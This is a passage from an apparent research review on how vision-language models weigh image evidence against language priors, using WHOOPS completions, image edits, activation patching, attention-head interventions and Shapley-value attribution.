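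The margins also allow a check against Bayes' rule. If the image added the same amount to every margin, an item whose margin was one logit higher without the image would also be one logit higher with it. Across ten models, the increase was 0.57 to 0.88 logits, and it was clearly below one on seven. The image therefore tended to shift the preference further when the prior was stronger. The models may give the prior too little weight once an image is present, as Barua and colleagues found for Qwen3.5. But Bayes' rule doesn't require the image association to be the same for every item, and errors in measuring the prior would also make the increase smaller than one.

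Three commercial models completed the WHOOPS sentences with a single word. For the items where they gave the expected answer without the image, the table shows how often they gave the answer that matched the image when it was included.

| Model | Clear image | Strongest blur | Cropped to the object | Random crop of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.1 | 76.1 | 83 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.0 | 84.2 | 91 | 30 |
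| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.1 | 90.8 | 90 | 51 |

Prior override is less common in the commercial models but still occurs in 5 to 10% of cases. The rates aren't strictly comparable with those of the open models, because the commercial models could write any word and the researchers dropped the 10 to 12% of replies to clear images that matched neither answer. The same blur was also milder on the commercial models' images because they were up to 1,024 pixels wide. The companies' interfaces didn't provide usable probabilities for measuring the prior, so the researchers used the open models' average instead. By this measure, the prior had a clear effect only on GPT-6.1 Sol.

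### Editing the object that contradicts the prior

Another WHOOPS picture shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of the expected parrot. Vankadaru and DuTell used a segmentation program to outline unexpected objects like the eagle, then edited either the object, everything else in the picture, or an equally large region elsewhere.

Blurring only the object lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91 logits, depending on the model, making the image's answer 1.8 to 6.8 times less probable relative to the expected one. Turning an equal area elsewhere grey lowered it by at most 0.13 logits. On nine models, turning the object grey reversed the result in 6 to 11% of the cases where the image's answer had been more probable, compared with 0 to 2% for the equal area. Turning the rest of the picture grey, about nine tenths of it, reversed 3 to 6%. Most of these results survived all the edits,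 which is unsurprising because an object such as an eagle is still recognizable in grey.

When the whole picture was heavily blurred, sharpening only the object raised the image's win rate by 10 to 35 points on all nine models tested, while sharpening an equal area elsewhere made little difference. On clear pictures, enlarging the object didn't raise the margin, and increasing its sharpness or contrast didn't raise the win rate. Cropping a clear picture to the object lowered the win rate on eight of nine models, by up to 13 points.

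An object's surroundings seem to help models in some ways and mislead them in others. A crop that shows only an eagle no longer shows whose shoulder it is on, which may make the sentence harder to complete. But Merlo and colleagues found that hiding the surroundings helped models name objects that clashed with the scene. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes a more selective edit, which masks only the image tokens that suggest the usual answer. This improved accuracy more than masking random tokens did, on all five tasks and for both models. The bias towards the expected answer can therefore come partly from the image, where a pirate's hat may suggest a parrot as strongly as the word "pirate" does.

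The object mattered less in ordinary photographs. NaturalBench pairs each yes-or-no question with two photographs that require different answers. In these photographs, turning the object grey shifted the margins of three LLaVA-type models about as much as turning everything else grey. The "expected" answer mostly reflected a general tendency towards "yes" or "no", so the test has less to do with knowledge about objects. The WHOOPS result may also depend on its images, which were designed to have a single element out of place.

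### Following the evidence through the layers

The same method works inside the network. In each layer, a language model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every position in the input sequence. The model predicts the answer from the last position, so information about the eagle has to reach that position from the image positions, which usually come first.

Activation patching traces this movement by copying activations from one run of the network into another. Vankadaru and DuTell ran a model on the original picture and on a grey copy, and the margin was usually lower for the grey copy. They then reran the original picture, replacing the activations in one group of layers with those from the grey copy, either at the image positions or at the answer position. If this lowered the margin as much as the grey copy had, the lost information was at those positions in those layers.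 The table shows the percentage of the drop that each replacement reproduced in LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 layers.

| Layers | Image positions | Answer position |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 100 | 0 |
| 8–11 | 98 | 2 |
| 12–15 | 95 | 12 |
| 16–19 | 77 | 37 |
| 20–23 | 28 | 65 |
| 24–27 | 7 | 86 |
| 28–31 | 3 | 88 |

The two columns must cross at some depth, because the image enters at the image positions and the prediction comes out at the answer position. In all eleven models, they crossed between 53% and 74% of the way through the network. The crossing depth shifted when the researchers replaced the grey copy with a different picture, so it is not a fixed property of a model.

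They repeated the test on sentences where the model already favoured the answer matching the image when it was given only the text. In nine models, the crossing fell in the same group of layers as before or the next one. The models therefore don't seem to have a special route for images that contradict the prior.

### Removing and amplifying attention heads

LLaVA-NeXT has 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between positions. To find those involved in the conflict, Ortu and colleagues converted each head's output at the last position directly into scores for the two answers. Most heads did not consistently favour either answer. The researchers selected the 20 that most favoured the image's answer and the 20 that most favoured the expected one. The first group gave 61% of its attention to the image, compared with 29% for the second and 22% for the average head. The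 layers' other main components, feed-forward blocks that process each position separately, more often favoured the expected answer.

Ortu and colleagues then reduced the attention weights on the image in the heads that favoured the image's answer, and increased the weights on the text in the others. The share of cases in which LLaVA-NeXT favoured the expected answer rose from 27% to 74%. The opposite change lowered the share only to 16%. The same changes to 100 random heads had little effect.

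Vankadaru and DuTell found a similar imbalance. They used half of the conflicts to select the 20 heads that contributed most to the image's answer, then tested those heads on the other half. In seven of the eight network designs, with Gemma-3 again the exception, replacing the heads' outputs with an average reversed 4 to 25% of the cases where the model had given the image's answer. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers reversed at most 6.5%. Amplifying the selected heads threefold restored the image's answer in 12 to 33% of the cases where the model had followed the prior.

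Even a third is a modest gain, because the answer already follows the image in most conflicts. If it does so in 75% of them, recovering a fifth of the rest adds 5 percentage points, but losing one in fifteen of the answers that already did cancels that gain. On ViLP, amplifying the selected heads worked better than amplifying random ones in only five of nine models, and it lost more of the answers that had followed the image than the researchers had set as acceptable. Of 19 tests they had specified in advance, two succeeded on every model, seven failed, seven had mixed results and three remained incomplete.

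Ortu and colleagues conclude that the model uses these heads only in conflicts, because reducing the heads' attention to the image didn't affect accuracy on POPE's questions about objects. But when Vankadaru and DuTell removed such heads on sentences without a conflict, the margin fell by about as much as in conflicts. Both results can be true, since a margin can shrink without changing a yes-or-no answer. Vankadaru and DuTell's result is better evidence, because they compared the same kind of sentence with and without a conflict and measured the preference itself. It suggests that the heads carry visual information in general.

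Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five models objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the strawberry in the picture was or what colour strawberries usually are. The models named the usual colour only 18 to 56% of the time when asked for it, and most of their errors named the colour in the picture. Removing a few attention heads that promoted the usual colour (2.5 to 4.8% of the total) changed 68 to 96% of the correct answers about the usual colour, but at most 7.5% of the correct answers about the colour in the picture.

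They conclude that a model follows the image by default and needs extra components to answer from memory. However, they found these heads by comparing the two questions, so the heads may carry out the instruction in the word "usually". A model that writes "parrot" for an eagle on a pirate's shoulder hasn't been asked what usually sits there, so its error may have a different cause.

### Shares of influence for text and image

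Another kind of intervention hides parts of the input and calculates how much each part contributed to the model's output, such as the probability of an answer. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) does this with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the parts of the input and the result is the output. A part's Shapley value is the change in the output from adding that part, averaged over every possible order of adding the parts.

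For an invented example with two pieces, suppose an answer has a probability of 0.1 with neither the question nor the image, 0.5 with the question alone, 0.2 with the image alone and 0.9 with both. The values are then

$$\phi_{\text{image}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.2 - 0.1) + (0.9 - 0.5)\big] = 0.25$$

$$\phi_{\text{text}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.5 - 0.1) + (0.9 - 0.2)\big] = 0.55$$

Adding the image raises the probability by 0.1 if it is added before the text and by 0.4 if it is added after, so the image's value is the average, 0.25. The text's value is 0.55, which is 69% of the full rise of 0.8, from 0.1 to 0.9.

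MM-SHAP treats every word and image patch as a piece and estimates the values from random combinations, with masked words and blacked-out patches. It then ignores whether each value is positive or negative and adds up the sizes:

$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{\text{words}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{words}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{\text{patches}} |\phi_j|}$$

On VALSE's captions, the average text share was 51% for CLIP, 42% for LXMERT and 56 to 62% for four versions of ALBEF, another model that judges whether image and text match. For models that generate text, *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* computes the contributions for each output token and averages them. Four such models had text shares of 85 to 97% when answering questions about photographs. The share was 1 to 30 points lower when they explained their answers.

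The text includes the question, so a text share of 90% doesn't mean that the language prior determined 90% of the answer. Even a model that had recognised a bus's colour perfectly would need the question "What color is the bus?" to determine what to report. Parcalabescu and Frank designed the share to be independent of accuracy, since a model can rely heavily on an image and still misread it. They found no correlation between the two on VALSE. LXMERT's accuracy, for example, fell below chance on the adversarial counting set, but its text share there was 46.4%, almost the same as the 47.3% for small numbers.

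The share also depends on how the input is divided. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, calculated both the total contribution of a video's frames and the average per frame. VideoLLaMA3, which they tested with up to 180 frames, relied strongly on the video by the first measure but much less by the second, because many small contributions add up. Ignoring the signs of the contributions also inflates the total. Two patches that contribute +0.1 and −0.1 cancel out in the answer but add 0.2 to the image's total.

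Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the signs in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* and measure something closer to the language prior. Their score is high when the words move the prediction towards the answer the model gives without the image, and low when the image moves it away from that answer. They tested nine models on pictures that contradict common sense. In the lowest-scoring tenth of cases, 96% of the answers were correct, compared with 15% in the highest-scoring tenth.

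Much of this relationship follows from the design of the test. Each question has only two possible answers, and the common-sense one is wrong, so a prediction close to the text-only answer will usually be an error. On ordinary photographs, a wrong answer had a higher score than a right one only 63 to 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also trained eight models to lower the score, which raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points over the same training without that objective. But they measured this gain on pictures from the two-answer test, where moving away from the text-only answer is nearly always right.

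### Whether the two contributions have separate places in the network

Microsoft's 2014 system had a separate language model that its designers could inspect and reweight. In current models, one can still identify a vision encoder and a language model, but these don't correspond to the image's contribution and the prior, respectively. The attention heads that carry the evidence about the eagle to the answer are inside the language model. Prior override also occurs in Fuyu, which has no vision encoder and feeds image patches directly into the language model, and in Emu3, which converts images into tokens from the same vocabulary as text.

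Image and text are easiest to tell apart at the input. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) found that a linear classifier could perfectly distinguish image tokens from text tokens before the language model processed them. When a photograph and its caption disagreed, the best models almost always reported the content of whichever the question asked about.

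Visual evidence and the language prior become harder to separate deeper in the network. In three LLaVA-type models, Vankadaru and DuTell removed the 256 directions along which the activations at the image positions varied most. This reversed 34 to 42% of the answers that had followed the image over the prior, but only 3 to 5% of those that had followed the prior, so it mainly removed visual evidence. Removing these directions at the answer position instead reversed at least as large a share of the answers that had followed the prior as of those that had followed the image. The result at the image positions held in four of the six other network designs they tested.

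Some information also belongs to neither source alone. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) divides the information that vision (V) and language (L) provide about an answer Y into four parts:

$$I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

R is redundant information, which either source could supply, as when both the word "polar" and the picture indicate a bear. U_V and U_L are each available from only one source. S is synergy, which requires both, such as the colour of the particular bus a question asks about. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same division because an older measure gives only redundancy minus synergy, so a result of zero could mean none of either or a lot of both. These quantities are averages over many inputs, so they don't divide the score of an individual caption.

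A caption's log-probability still splits exactly into prior and image association, but the split describes only the network's output and doesn't assign either part to particular layers or heads.

### From one word to a whole caption

Most of these experiments test short answers, but the unfinished sentences are close to captions. "The wolf is howling at the sun" and "The wolf is howling at the moon" differ only in the last word, so the WHOOPS results apply fairly directly to such pairs of captions. They suggest that when the prior favours the false caption, open models would still rank the true one first in roughly two thirds to four fifths of pairs.

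These results may not hold for captions that differ earlier. After "A parrot", for example, the words "on a pirate's shoulder" are easy to predict, which may offset part of the penalty for the wrong bird. Choosing among thousands of unrelated captions resembles these tests even less, because the candidates differ in subject, length and style. The tests also don't show whether the score of an accurate caption drops because the picture is odd. They compare two answers for one picture, so anything that lowers the probability of both equally leaves the margin between them unchanged.

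*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies Shapley values to the log-probability of a complete output. It measures how far the log-probability falls when padding replaces the image, the prompt text or both, and divides the total fall between image and prompt. If a captioning model has no prompt, the image gets all the credit, and its Shapley value is the caption's log-probability with the image minus its log-probability with padding. This is the image association, with padding as the null image. The language prior is the baseline to which this value is added, so the image's share would be 100% even for a caption with a very strong prior.
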